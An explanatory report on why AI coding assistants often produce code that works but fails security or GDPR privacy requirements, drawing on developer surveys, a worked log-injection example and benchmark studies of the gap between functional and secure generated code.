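# Obstacles to getting secure and privacy-compliant code from AI programming assistants

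## What does it mean for generated code to meet a security or privacy requirement?

An AI programming assistant, or coding assistant, is a tool that writes or changes code on request. Today's coding assistants run on large language models (LLMs), which are neural networks trained on huge collections of text and source code to continue whatever text they receive. Developers use these assistants for a growing share of new software, and much of the resulting code works on the first attempt. But working code can still let an attacker in or keep personal data that the company running it has no right to keep.

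### Kinds of coding assistant

Autocomplete tools came first, with Deep TabNine in July 2019 and GitHub Copilot in June 2021, according to the timeline in *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026). An autocomplete tool runs inside the code editor. It receives the code around the cursor and any other context the editor attaches, and returns the next few lines or a whole function, which the developer accepts, adapts and runs. Chat assistants followed with ChatGPT in November 2022. They receive a written question and any code the developer pastes in, and return a snippet or an explanation. The developer then copies the snippet into the project by hand.

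Coding agents are the newest form of AI programming assistant. *Agentic Much?* (2026), a study of their adoption on the code-hosting site GitHub, defines a coding agent as an LLM that works towards a set goal by calling software tools in a loop. The model proposes an action, such as opening a file or running the project's tests. The surrounding software carries out the action and returns the result to the model, which proposes the next one, and so on until it stops. An agent receives a goal and a repository (a project's full set of files). It returns edits across many of those files, often as a diff (a list of the changed lines) or a pull request (a proposal to merge the changes into the shared project).

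Where the context comes from matters most for security and privacy. According to *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026), the editor computes the context beforehand in older tools, whereas an agent can search the code base for what it needs. With agents, however, people inspect each line less. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) grades the tools by what a person still approves. With autocomplete, the person approves every suggestion before it enters the file. With a tool that edits several files, the person approves a whole set of changes at a time, and an agent that runs unattended in the cloud may get no approval of its individual steps. A product's name doesn't reliably show where its context comes from or what a person approves. Copilot, for example, began as autocomplete and now has an agent mode, one of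 several convergences that *Agentic Education* (2026) describes.

### Functional, security and privacy requirements

A functional requirement specifies what the program must do for its intended users, such as showing a customer the right balance. A security requirement specifies what the program must prevent when someone attacks or misuses it. A privacy requirement specifies which personal data the program may collect, use, share and keep, for what purposes, and for how long.

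Developers usually check a functional requirement by running the program on a typical input and seeing that the output is right. The requirement covers more inputs than anyone will try, since a sorting function ought to sort every list. But users keep supplying new inputs, and failures tend to show up as wrong results or crashes, which they report.

Most security requirements differ in that they rule out some bad event for every input an outsider can send. One input that triggers the event shows that the code fails the requirement, but a thousand that don't trigger it can't prove that the code meets it, because an attacker can look for another. Ordinary use doesn't provide much evidence either. As Siddiq, Rahman and Santos (2026) point out in *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code*, vulnerabilities can stay latent until someone exploits them. A program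 can therefore satisfy all its users for years with the flaw still in it.

Privacy requirements are also largely prohibitions, such as not using data beyond the stated purpose or keeping copies after the retention period ends, but code can violate them without an attacker or unusual input. For example, a sign-up form that collects an unnecessary date of birth violates a privacy requirement every time it works as designed, and nothing in its output looks wrong.

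Some requirements do call for the code to do something, such as delete a customer's records on request. A demonstration can show the records being deleted from the main database, but it is harder to show that no copy survives in a backup, which is again a negative claim.

A security test checks part of a security requirement by running the program on an attack input. The test fails if the attack succeeds, so a pass means only that this attack did not work. A program that does nothing would pass every such test. Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026) therefore argue in *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* that testers must assess functionality and security together, and Siddiq and colleagues count code as secure only if it passes its functional tests and every exploit against it fails.

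### Catalogues of security flaws

To write an attack input, a tester has to know what kind of flaw to look for. The American non-profit MITRE maintains a public catalogue, the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), with a numbered entry for each type of weakness. MITRE (2025) counted 943 types in April 2025. CWE-532, for example, is the writing of sensitive information to a log file. GCVE's *Insertion of Sensitive Information into Log File*, a page in a public vulnerability database, lists an instance from 2025, in which software for connecting to the data platform Snowflake wrote an encryption key to a local log whenever its debugging mode was on.

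The OWASP Top 10, from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a much shorter list that ranks the most serious risks for web applications. The current edition (OWASP, 2025) sorts 248 CWEs into ten categories. Broken access control, which lets users reach data or actions that should be closed to them, ranks first, and injection, in which a program treats hostile input as commands or markup, ranks fifth. Eight categories come from test data on more than 2.8 million applications. Practitioners chose the other two in a survey, because the data mostly reflect what the industry can test for automatically. One of those two is security logging and alerting failures, which OWASP expects the data always to under-represent.

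### Privacy principles in law

For privacy the usual reference is a statute. The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. "Processing" covers nearly anything a program can do with such data, including recording and storing it. Five of the GDPR's provisions bear directly on program code:

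- Purpose limitation (Article 5): an organisation may collect personal data only for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes, and may not go on to use them in ways incompatible with those purposes.
- Data minimisation (Article 5): the data must be adequate, relevant and limited to what the purposes make necessary.
- Storage limitation (Article 5): the organisation may keep data in a form that identifies people only for as long as the purposes require.
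- Erasure (Article 17): a person can have their data deleted without undue delay on certain grounds, for instance when the organisation no longer needs them for the original purpose.
- Data protection by design (Article 25): the organisation must build these principles into its systems through technical and organisational measures, starting when it decides how to process the data.

Most of the GDPR's Article 5 principles depend on the purpose of the processing. The controller, meaning the person or body that decides why and how to process the data, chooses that purpose and must be able to demonstrate that it complies with the principles.

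The text may still change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments, including one to narrow the definition of personal data. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reported in October 2026 that the member states had agreed to keep the existing definition, while the European Parliament had not yet settled its position.

### One line in a log

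Suppose a developer asks for a function that writes each incoming message to a log, the running record that administrators consult when something has gone wrong. The assistant returns a Python function built around this expression:

```
f"[{timestamp}] Received: {msg}"
```

Python replaces the names in curly brackets with their current values. If the message "hello" arrives at nine o'clock, the log entry is `[09:00:00] Received: hello`. A functional test that sends "hello" and checks for that entry will pass.

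Now an attacker sends a message that contains a line break. It consists of "hello", the line break, and then some text in the format of a log entry. The log afterwards looks like this:

```
[09:00:00] Received: hello
[09:00:01] Received: please close my account
```

Nobody sent the second message, but nothing in the log distinguishes it from a real one. This weakness is CWE-117, also known as log injection or log forging. MITRE's *CWE-117* gives a similar Java example, where an attacker submits a value with encoded line breaks to plant a false record that the user "badguy" has logged out. Attackers can use forged entries to cover their tracks or implicate somebody else. Malformed entries can also make the log unreadable to software that processes it automatically.

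A security test for this weakness sends a message with a line break in it and checks that the log grows by one entry only. The function above fails. It passes once the developer removes line breaks from the message before writing it:

```
msg = msg.replace("\r", "").replace("\n", "")
```

The two symbols stand for the two characters that can end a line. The original expression comes from a study by Santos de Moura and colleagues, who describe the repair as a single step, though models from every family they tested nearly always omit it.

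The repair assumes that whatever reads the log treats each line as one entry and gives no other character a special meaning. If administrators view the log in a web browser, for example, a message containing HTML might do damage without any line break. MITRE recommends encoding the output in a form that the component reading it can handle.

The repaired function resists forged entries, but if the next message is "Please send the invoice to anna@example.org", it writes Anna's email address to disk. Her address is personal data, and storing it counts as processing. Whether the company may store it depends on facts that aren't in the function.

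Two companies could run the same function and differ in whether they can justify it under Article 5. If one keeps the log for seven days to trace lost messages, lets two administrators read it, and has found that it cannot trace messages without their text, it has a reasonable case. If the other never deletes its logs and lets its marketing staff search them for addresses to write to, its use is very hard to reconcile with purpose limitation or storage limitation. The first company's case would weaken if a message number worked just as well for tracing, since data minimisation would then count against keeping the text. Dropping the log altogether would create a security risk, because a company without usable logs has trouble detecting an attack.

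Part of a privacy requirement can be visible in code. In *Many a Little Makes a Mickle*, a study of Android apps, Liao, Xing and colleagues (2026) treat data minimisation as something developers can apply line by line, because code determines what an app collects, transmits, stores and retains. One of their risky patterns, close to the example here, is an app writing a login token (a secret that proves who the user is) to its log. In the safer version, the app does this only in debug builds, which developers run for testing. They also want stored data to have an expiry time, after which the app deletes it automatically. A fixed rule suits login tokens because a released app has little reason to log them. Such a rule is harder to write for message text, because the need to log it depends on what the log is for. This difficulty often arises when turning legal principles into code.

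### Where the log line can go wrong

One barrier is that the developer's request may not state the requirement. A developer who asks for code to "write each incoming message to the log" hasn't said how to handle line breaks or email addresses, perhaps because they didn't think of them or took them for granted. Adding "make it secure and GDPR-compliant" gives a goal but leaves the requirement vague. The function could mask addresses, drop the message text, or keep everything for a week, and any of these could be right depending on the company.

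Missing knowledge of the system is another obstacle. Whether the code meets the requirement can depend on whether `msg` comes from strangers or from a part of the program that has already cleaned it, whether the logging library neutralises line breaks, which programs read the log, and when the server deletes it. An autocomplete tool that works from the open file will have little of this information. An agent can search the repository, where it may well find the library and perhaps the deletion schedule. The company's reason for keeping messages is more likely to be in a privacy notice or a contract, or known only to a few employees.

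Even with a complete request and full knowledge, somebody has to check the result, and checks have limits. The line-break test covers one attack. Static analysis, which automatically inspects source code without running it, covers more and can trace a data flow, the path data takes from where it enters a system to where the system stores, shows or sends it. MITRE rates static analysis as highly effective against CWE-117 but notes that it finds only some instances. It could show that message text reaches the log in the repaired function. To decide whether the text may stay there, an auditor would have to look at the company's stated purpose, deletion settings and list of people with access.

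## What do developers say stands in the way?

Developers name distrust more often than any particular fault in the code. *How Are We Doing With Using AI-Based Programming Assistants For Privacy-Related Code* (Madampe, Grundy and Arachchilage, 2025) asked 51 professional developers about the challenges of getting privacy-compliant code from a coding assistant, and 33 mentioned not trusting the tool. The two categories of answer about faults in the code had 15 mentions in total. Surveys on security show the same widespread worry and give little more detail on what goes wrong. Developers' reports are therefore a good source of hypotheses about the obstacles but a poor guide to how large each one is.

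### Experience with privacy-related code

Madampe and colleagues recruited respondents through Prolific, a website for recruiting research participants, and paid each £6 for a questionnaire of 15 to 20 minutes. The respondents had a median of nine years in the software industry, and ChatGPT was the assistant they used most.

Of the 51 respondents, 33 had expected, when they first used an assistant, that its code would meet the key privacy requirements. But when asked how often the code met privacy requirements they hadn't requested, the most common answer was "sometimes", given by 20. Twenty-seven said they always put extra effort into checking whether the code met those requirements. Twenty-two never used an assistant to write code for privacy requirements, and 21 wrote that code by hand most of the time.

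Respondents also described the challenges in their own words, and the researchers sorted these answers into four categories. One person could appear in several.

- Distrust (33 respondents): many would not trust an assistant with sensitive data, or thought that a person had to stay involved. Some generated code from made-up example data and adapted it afterwards, while others turned to colleagues.
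- Extra effort (18): they had to check privacy-related code more carefully than other generated code, which took time from other work.
- Requirements not fulfilled (10): the assistant did not grasp privacy rules or the needs of the particular software, or might not keep up as privacy policies changed.
- Poor output (5): the code was buggy or inconsistent. One developer with 20 years' experience traced discrepancies to the differing privacy rules of Australia's states and territories.

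The distrust category combines at least two problems. Some developers don't want to paste personal data into a tool that someone else runs, and some doubt that the code will handle such data properly. Running the assistant on the company's own servers might satisfy the first group but wouldn't help the second, and the counts don't separate them. Extra effort partly results from distrust, since developers who doubt the code have to check it. Only the last two categories describe code that fell short, and the distinction between them is unclear. The Australian example is classed as poor output, but it could equally be classed as a failure to meet a legal requirement.

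### The improvements developers asked for

The same respondents suggested changes to the tools, which Madampe and colleagues grouped as follows.

| Improvement | Respondents (of 51) | What it would involve |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of different privacy laws | 14 | Better training, on reliable and verified code, so that the assistant can follow laws that vary by country and region |
| Warnings and recommendations | 9 | Detecting that code processes sensitive user data and telling the developer about the risks |
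| Ease of use and control | 7 | Letting the developer choose the level of compliance with a given regulation, or returning more general code to build on |
| Transparency from the provider | 6 | A clearer account of how the company behind the tool uses data |
| Self-testing | 4 | Checking the code against privacy requirements before returning it |
| Agreed standards | 4 | A defined set of privacy requirements for every assistant to follow |
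| Explanations | 2 | Comments that give the reasons and sources for privacy-related code |
| Highlighting | 2 | Marking the passages that may violate a requirement |
| Certification | 1 | An outside audit of the tool |

The most popular request, knowledge of different laws, would solve only part of the problem. Compliance can also depend on the company's purpose, as with the message log, and someone would have to tell the assistant that purpose even if it knew the whole of the GDPR. Self-testing also depends on what people tell the assistant, because it can test only for requirements that someone has stated precisely enough to test.

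Some suggestions, such as warnings, highlighting and explanations, would help the developer rather than the assistant. They are meant to direct the developer's attention, and they leave the decision to the developer. They would be useful even if the assistant never learned the facts that determine whether the code complies, as long as the developer knows those facts.

### Limits of the privacy survey

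The 51 participants were paid volunteers from one website, not a random sample of developers. Of the participants, 65% expected assistants to meet privacy requirements. Even if the sample had been random, the share among all developers could be anywhere from about half to three quarters.

Ten of the 51 never used coding assistants. They are presumably among the 22 who never used one for privacy requirements. If so, only 12 of the 41 people who use assistants (29%) avoid them for privacy requirements, much less than the 43% that Madampe and colleagues report. The ten could also only have guessed how often generated code meets a privacy requirement.

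The answers describe older tools, though it is hard to say how old because the paper doesn't date the survey. The paper came out in June 2025, and its newest dated reference is from September 2023. The tools it names are mainly chat and autocomplete assistants, and Madampe and colleagues warn that assistants may have changed since their respondents used them. A developer whose main complaint in 2024 was that ChatGPT knew nothing about the project might have a different complaint about an agent that can read the whole repository.

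Some printed percentages don't match their counts. The 14 of 51 respondents who asked for knowledge of privacy laws are listed as 24.75%, which should be 27.5%, and the 32 who used ChatGPT are listed as 61.54%, which should be 62.7%. These errors are too small to affect any finding, but the counts are safer to quote.

A bigger difficulty is that Madampe and colleagues define "privacy" as keeping data safe from unauthorised access, although they also mention data minimisation and retention as measures that protect it. Their definition is closer to a security requirement than to the GDPR's rules about purpose and storage. A respondent thinking of leaks could report that the code met its privacy requirements even if it collected data that the company had no right to collect.

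### Worries about security

The security surveys are larger, and for two of them it is clearer when respondents were using the tools. Kudriavtseva, Hotak and Gadyatskaya (2025), in *My Code Is Less Secure with Gen AI*, surveyed 105 people between May and July 2024, recruiting them at conferences and through their own networks. About half were students, hobbyists, freelancers and others who did not call themselves professional developers. A quarter were confident in the security of AI-generated code compared with their own, 43% were not, and the rest were neutral. Kudriavtseva and colleagues note that an earlier qualitative study by Klemmer and colleagues also found general distrust of the security of generated code.

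Respondents to the Leiden survey chose the risks they saw from a list. The most common choice was over-reliance on AI without human oversight (65%), followed by the repetition of similar vulnerabilities across generated code (59%), the introduction of new ones (52%), and privacy and ethical concerns (48%). These figures are far higher than the share of developers who told Madampe and colleagues that assistants failed to meet privacy requirements (10 of 51), but the questions differed. Ticking a risk on a list takes less conviction than thinking of it and writing it down, and developers can perceive a risk without having experienced the failure.

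The surveys' findings on effort are more consistent. In the Leiden survey, 44% of respondents said they spent more time on security reviews of generated code than of their own, while 20% disagreed. When asked to recommend security practices, 82% chose thoroughly reviewing and understanding all generated code before integrating it, and 62% chose scanning tools.

Coding agents have made that advice harder to follow. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026. Of these, 64% were very or extremely concerned about insecure generated code, and 68% about leaks of personal data. Large or multi-file changes were difficult to review for 55%, and 51% had difficulty spotting problems in code that looked plausible. Only 2% generally had no trouble reviewing an agent's code, and 69% agreed that reading line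 by line could not keep up with the amount of code agents produce.

Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 professional engineers between November 2025 and January 2026 for *From Preventive to Reactive*. One engineer said that "code can look correct but still be insecure", and most rated their trust in AI between 4 and 7 out of 10. Several had worked out precautions that their employers had not taught them, such as taking away an agent's permission to write files or asking it, once the code worked, whether any security concerns remained.

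In the survey by Wu and colleagues, more users of agents had intervened because the agent misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction (65%) than because it changed more than they had requested (51%) or was about to run a risky or destructive command (34%). Of the respondents, 65% wanted agents to check in more often before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted this when instructions were ambiguous. These answers come closest to the obstacle of the unstated requirement. Most respondents who mentioned it attributed it to the agent's misunderstanding, though an ambiguous instruction is at least partly the responsibility of the person who wrote it.

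Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), with 30,903 responses, is far larger than any academic survey. Stack Overflow has a commercial interest in the answers because it sells data and a knowledge product for companies' AI systems. The sample is also self-selected, and Our World in Data notes that frequent users of the site are more likely to see the survey. Unlike the smaller surveys, it includes a question about when developers trust AI output. Of the 14,304 people who answered, 48% trust it when they can easily verify it, 16% trust it only for low-risk tasks, 12% don't trust it for most work tasks, and 7% trust it for many tasks, including important decisions.

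The largest group trusts AI "when I can easily verify the output." That condition is hard to meet for security and privacy, because running the code on ordinary inputs verifies little about either. We can therefore infer very little from this group's answer about whether they trust AI to meet security and privacy requirements.

Stack Overflow presents the 2026 result as a jump in trust, from 31% of respondents in 2025 to 87%. The comparison is unsound because the answer options changed. The 87% includes everyone who chose a conditional answer, even those who trust AI only with low-risk work. The 2025 question was about the accuracy of AI output, which 46% did not trust, according to Stack Overflow (2025). ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026) reports that 81% had concerns about security and data privacy when using AI agents in 2025. That figure is also hard to interpret, because it combines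 two concerns in one question and does not measure how strongly people held them.

Surprisingly little of this research covers security. *Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise* (Vukovic, Krishna and colleagues, 2026) reviews 35 surveys of users, nearly all from 2024 and 2025. Four of them dealt with quality assurance and one with security-related programming. Most of the surveys covered ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot, and the reviewers found a notable lack of work on agents. Productivity was the benefit users reported most.

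Vukovic and colleagues also surveyed 57 people at one technology company in May 2025. Respondents ranked correctness as the most valuable feature overall, but sales staff gave special weight to security, and researchers to customisation for their own code bases. Nearly a third of respondents worked in finance and operations, so the survey reflects the company's users of coding assistants in general more than its software engineers. Even so, the differences between divisions suggest that developers don't share one view of what an assistant is for.

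### Who developers think is responsible

Developers who don't think compliance is their job are less likely to mention it in a request to an AI assistant. Developers give different answers about whether it is their job, partly because researchers have asked about different risks.

For *I Don't Use AI for Everything* (2024), Pan, Wang and colleagues interviewed 19 software practitioners between April and August 2024. Eleven thought the company should manage the security and privacy risks of AI tools. Four named a specialised team within the company, and three saw a role for the AI provider. One engineer said he worried less about the risks once the company had taken responsibility for them. Madampe and colleagues, however, found that many of the respondents who complained of extra effort saw meeting privacy requirements as their own duty.

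The two results are compatible. The interviewees in Pan and colleagues' study were mostly thinking of what goes into the tool, such as proprietary source code or customer data, which a company can control by deciding which tools its staff may use. The respondents in the privacy survey were thinking of the code the tool produces. A company-wide policy can't settle whether one function should store an email address, so someone working on the code has to decide.

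Few of the 19 practitioners interviewed knew even prominent privacy laws such as the GDPR, and they rarely considered regulation when adopting AI tools. Some thought regulatory compliance was the responsibility of the tool provider or their company's security department. Only one interviewee worked under a written code of conduct that covered AI, and most companies relied on informal reminders. A privacy requirement could therefore easily be missed if the developer assumes that the security department has dealt with it and the department assumes that the developer will catch problems in review.

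Twelve of the 19 also paid little attention to the risk notices that AI tools display, or didn't notice them. The warnings that nine respondents in the privacy survey wanted might therefore be overlooked too. However, the existing notices were general, such as a line under the input box stating that answers are for reference only. Developers might pay more attention to a warning attached to a particular line of code, but neither study tested one.

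One engineer interviewed by Bappy and colleagues also criticized employers, saying that many executives were pushing AI without understanding its vulnerabilities. A better model would not remove time pressure from employers, and that pressure could get worse if managers respond to faster code generation by shortening deadlines.

### Novices and experts

More experienced developers seem warier of generated code, though the evidence is weaker than it looks from the headline figures. Kudriavtseva and colleagues asked respondents to rate their skill at writing secure code with and without AI. Without AI, the ratings rose with experience. With AI, 20% of respondents rated themselves higher and 24% lower. The increases were mostly among juniors and the decreases mostly among seniors. Among people with more than ten years' experience, the share who called themselves advanced fell from 70% without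 AI to 10% with it.

That group probably contained about ten people, judging by the percentages. The reported correlations between skill and experience, 0.94 without AI and almost exactly zero with it, appear to describe six experience groups rather than 105 individuals, because ranking the groups' average ratings reproduces both values. The difference in outright distrust is also only about three people, since roughly two juniors (5%) and five seniors (15%) had no confidence at all in the security of generated code. The survey's two statistical tests by experience, on time spent coding and time spent reviewing security, found no significant difference.

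Kudriavtseva and colleagues suggest that juniors may overrate their ability because they know less about the flaws in generated code. But both groups could also be right. An assistant's average suggestion can be less secure than what a skilled senior developer would write by hand, yet might be more secure than what a beginner would write. Researchers can't tell from self-ratings which explanation is correct, because the ratings don't include the code.

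In interviews by Bappy and colleagues, more experienced engineers described their security concerns more specifically and named kinds of vulnerability more precisely, while juniors more often regarded security as something to catch in review. In a subsequent coding task, however, the period in which engineers had entered the profession did not reliably predict who handled security well. Fourteen people did the task, so only a very strong relationship would have been visible.

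Individual habits may matter more than seniority. Wu and colleagues asked developers how much autonomy they gave their agents in 11 kinds of work. Those who were permissive in one kind of work tended to be permissive in others. Differences between developers accounted for 28% of the variation in the answers, compared with 2% for differences between kinds of work. Respondents were somewhat stricter about security and compliance, where 39% gave the agent high autonomy, than about testing, where 53% did.

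### What self-reports miss

Developers can only report the failures they notice, and ordinary use reveals few security or privacy failures. The people answering these surveys have therefore probably seen an unrepresentative part of the problem. Those who have never noticed a flaw may think the code is fine, while those who have read about a dramatic leak may overestimate how often leaks happen.

*Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* provides some direct evidence of the first kind of error. In this 2026 experiment with 44 professional developers, no participant produced a fully secure solution, with or without Copilot, and many did not realise it.

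Self-reports also tend to leave out what the developer failed to do. The four obstacles in the privacy survey don't include failing to tell the assistant what was needed. Yet in the coding sessions that Bappy and colleagues observed, none of the 14 participants mentioned security in their first prompt, even though they had just discussed it in an interview. An obstacle like this can be common and still rarely appear in questionnaire answers, because developers would have to remember what they left out.

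Developers' concern is also a poor indicator of how carefully they check what agents do. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 73% knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents. Of these, 70% often approved some type of agent action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. This doesn't show that knowing about incidents makes people careless, and the approval figures are self-reported.

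### Claims that measurement can test

Distrust is an attitude, and no benchmark can refute it. The reasons that developers give for it do make predictions about code and about people, and researchers can test those:

- Generated code often works without meeting its security or privacy requirements. If so, many programs that pass their functional tests should fail a security test for the same task.
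- Assistants meet such requirements only sometimes unless the developer asks. Giving an assistant the same task with and without the requirement would show how much asking helps, and whether a precise request does better than a general plea for secure code.
- Assistants don't know enough about privacy law or the system at hand. If missing knowledge is the obstacle, then supplying the relevant rule or fact should make more of the code comply. If it makes no difference, the cause lies elsewhere.
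- Flaws in plausible-looking code are hard to spot, and review takes too long. Researchers can give developers code with known flaws, count how many they find and time them.
- Self-testing, warnings and explanations would help. An experiment can compare failure rates with and without each aid, as long as it also counts false alarms, lost time and programs that stop working.

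## How often does generated code work and still fail a security test?

Generated code often works and still fails a security test, but the rate depends heavily on the task. When the newest models write a single function, 13% to 28% of their attempts work but are insecure. When coding agents add a feature to a large existing project, roughly half of the strongest agents' working results fail the security tests. For agents built on 2025 models, the share was about four in five. Researchers chose these tasks because the code could contain a known flaw, so the figures don't measure the failure rate of generated code in general.

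### Measuring the gap

A model can answer the same request differently each time, so researchers usually have it attempt each task repeatedly. Suppose a model makes *n* attempts at a task, of which *p* pass the functional tests and *b* pass both the functional and the security tests. Researchers then calculate two probabilities for *k* attempts picked at random from the *n*. The chance that at least one of them works is func@k, and the chance that at least one both works and is secure is func-sec@k:

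$$\text{func@}k = 1-\frac{\binom{n-p}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}} \qquad\qquad \text{func-sec@}k = 1-\frac{\binom{n-b}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The symbol $\binom{n}{k}$ is the number of ways to pick *k* attempts out of *n*, so the fraction in the formula for func@k is the chance that none of the picked attempts work. When *k* = 1, the formulas reduce to *p*/*n* and *b*/*n*. A benchmark's score is the average over all its tasks.

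The functionality-security gap is the difference between the two scores. The conditional vulnerability rate looks only at the programs that work, and is the share of them that fail the security test:

$$\text{gap}(k) = \text{func@}k - \text{func-sec@}k \qquad\qquad \text{conditional vulnerability rate} = \frac{p-b}{p}$$

For example, if four of five attempts work and two of those four are also secure, the gap for one attempt is 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4, and the conditional vulnerability rate is 50%. With two picks, func@2 is 1, because only one attempt doesn't work, and func-sec@2 is 0.7, so the gap shrinks to 0.3. With four picks it disappears. But more attempts help only developers who can tell which programs are secure, and they would already have a security test, so the figures for one attempt are closer to ordinary use.

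The gap and the conditional vulnerability rate can lead to different judgments of the same model. In the study by Santos de Moura and colleagues, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro has a func@1 of 0.94 and a gap of 0.28, so 66% of its attempts work and are secure. Its conditional vulnerability rate is 0.28/0.94, or about 30%. Gemini 1.5 Pro, released two years earlier, had a func@1 of 0.69 and a gap of about 0.31, so its conditional rate is about 45%. The newer model's gap is only slightly smaller, but its working programs are much less likely to be insecure. The gap shows how much insecure code a team would miss if it ran only functional tests. The conditional rate is more useful to a developer deciding whether to trust a working program.

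### Three generations of models on single functions

Santos de Moura and colleagues tested whether newer models write more secure code, using CWEval, a benchmark of 119 small tasks in five programming languages that cover 31 CWEs. For each task, the model receives the start of a source file, which contains the function's name and inputs, the libraries it may use, and a comment on what the function should do. The model then writes the body of the function. Every task involves a security-sensitive operation, such as writing a message to a log, but the description doesn't mention security. The researchers then ran each program on ordinary inputs and on an attack input.

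The study covered 32 models from seven developers. It included three successive versions of each developer's main ("flagship") model, along with smaller, cheaper ("compact") models from some developers. With 100 attempts per task, the models produced 380,800 programs.

In all seven families, the newest flagship produced working and secure code more often than the first. The gap remained in every family, and with one attempt it ranged from 13 percentage points (OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol) to 28 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) for the newest flagships. The table shows how the gap changed between the first and newest flagship, in percentage points.

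| Family | Change with one attempt | Change with 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | −17.5 | −14.8 |
| DeepSeek | −9.4 | −16.0 |
| MiniMax | −5.6 | −8.5 |
| Qwen | −5.0 | −3.3 (not significant) |
| Z.ai | −4.6 | −7.7 |
| Moonshot | −3.7 | not significant |
| Google | −2.7 (not significant) | −10.7 |

These changes aren't a fair way to rank the developers because they cover very different periods. Google's three versions span two years, while MiniMax's span less than six months. OpenAI's gap was also slightly narrower for GPT-5, its middle version, than for GPT-5.6 Sol.

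Log injection (the forged log entry described earlier) and HTTP response splitting (CWE-113) hardly improved anywhere. A web server sends headers, which are lines of instructions for the browser, before the page itself. If a program copies a visitor's input into a header without removing line breaks, an attacker can add headers or replace the page. The generated programs typically checked that the value had the right type and then used it with its line breaks intact. At least one model can often avoid response splitting, since more than half of GPT-5's working programs for this weakness were secure, but GPT-5.6 Sol lost part of that gain.

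Newer models also introduced flaws that older ones had avoided. In one task, the program searches a text for a pattern, and the user supplies both. Older models wrote code that searched for the exact characters. The newest flagship models from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek wrote code that treated the pattern as a regular expression, a compact notation for describing text, which lets the user search for much more. But some regular expressions take an extremely long time on certain texts, so an attacker who chooses both can stall the program. Gemini 3.1 Pro also mishandled integer overflow, where a number grows too large for the memory set aside for it, far more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, which almost never did.

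Cheaper, compact models sometimes write less secure code than their flagship counterparts. Santos de Moura and colleagues compared compact models with their flagships 22 times and found a significant difference in nine cases. The compact model had the wider gap in eight of them. The exception was Gemini 3.7 Flash, which did better than Gemini 3.1 Pro when each had one attempt.

*Smarter, but Not Safer* (Cannavale and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study on the same benchmark, reports better results than its title suggests. According to Santos de Moura and colleagues, it followed four versions each of GPT, Claude Sonnet and Llama, and found that the gap narrowed for GPT (from 0.360 to 0.144 with one attempt) and Claude but not for Llama, the only one of the three with publicly downloadable weights. Cannavale and colleagues interpreted this as a difference between proprietary and open models.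 The larger study contradicts that interpretation, because the gap narrowed for all five of its open families, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's gap was nearly as wide as that of Llama 4 Scout (0.296). In both studies, no family closed the gap, and log injection and response splitting persisted.

Results for individual weaknesses are less certain than the overall trend because several CWEs have only one or two tasks. CWEval is also older than most of the models, so its tasks may be in their training data. That could exaggerate the improvement, though it can't explain why the models barely improved on two weaknesses.

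### Features in real projects

A function written in isolation is a small part of what coding agents do. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, tested agents on whole repositories with a benchmark called SusVibes. "Vibe coding" means describing the wanted software in plain language and accepting the code with little review. Each of the 186 tasks requests a feature that a human programmer once implemented with a security flaw. Zhao and colleagues built the tasks as follows:

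1. They collected more than 20,000 published security fixes from the previous ten years. They kept fixes to Python projects that also changed the project's tests, since those tests might detect the flaw.
2. For each fix, they went back to the version of the project just before it, in which the feature worked but had the flaw.
3. One AI agent deleted the feature's code, and another wrote a request for the feature without mentioning the flaw. A third agent checked that the request covered everything in the corrected version. If it didn't, the process started again with a larger deletion.
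4. They ran the tests on three versions of the project. The version without the feature had to fail both sets of tests, the flawed version had to pass the functional tests and fail the security tests, and the corrected version had to pass both.
5. People checked every security test and rewrote those that would have rejected a secure solution merely for differing from the original fix.

The projects average 236,000 lines of code, and the reference solutions average 175. An agent can read the project, run its code and revise its work before submitting.

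Zhao and colleagues tested four models in each of three agent programs and gave the agents a general reminder to consider security. SWE-agent, an open-source agent, solved the most tasks when paired with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Its solutions passed the functional tests in 57.0% of tasks but passed both the functional and security tests in only 11.8%, which means 79.3% of the working solutions failed the security tests. Across all twelve combinations, the share that passed both ranged from 3.8% to 12.9%. Naming the exact weakness to avoid raised the share for SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4 from 11.8% to only 15.1%.

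One failure involved `verify_password()`, a function in the web framework Django that checks a password against the stored, scrambled version. The secure implementation does some dummy work when an account has no usable password, so the check takes about the same time as usual. The agent's version gave the right answer every time, but it returned immediately for those accounts. This made login measurably faster for them than for names that didn't exist. Ordinary users wouldn't notice the difference, but an attacker who timed the responses could find out which usernames were real.

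The models that solved more tasks didn't produce secure solutions at a higher rate. On the tasks that all four models solved, Gemini 2.5 Pro's solutions were secure 30.4% of the time, compared with 18.3% for Claude Sonnet 4, although Gemini solved far fewer tasks overall. This comparison covers few tasks, since Gemini 2.5 Pro never solved more than about a fifth of the benchmark.

### Scores for the newest agents

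The models in that experiment are now old. Endor Labs, a company that sells security tools for AI-written code, runs an extended version of SusVibes and regularly adds new models. This version has 200 tasks from 108 open-source Python projects, according to the company's *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark*. Endor Labs benefits from low scores, which support its case that coding agents need its product. But its results for older models are close to those of Zhao and colleagues. SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4 produced functional code for 55.3% of tasks and code that was both functional and secure for 7.8%.

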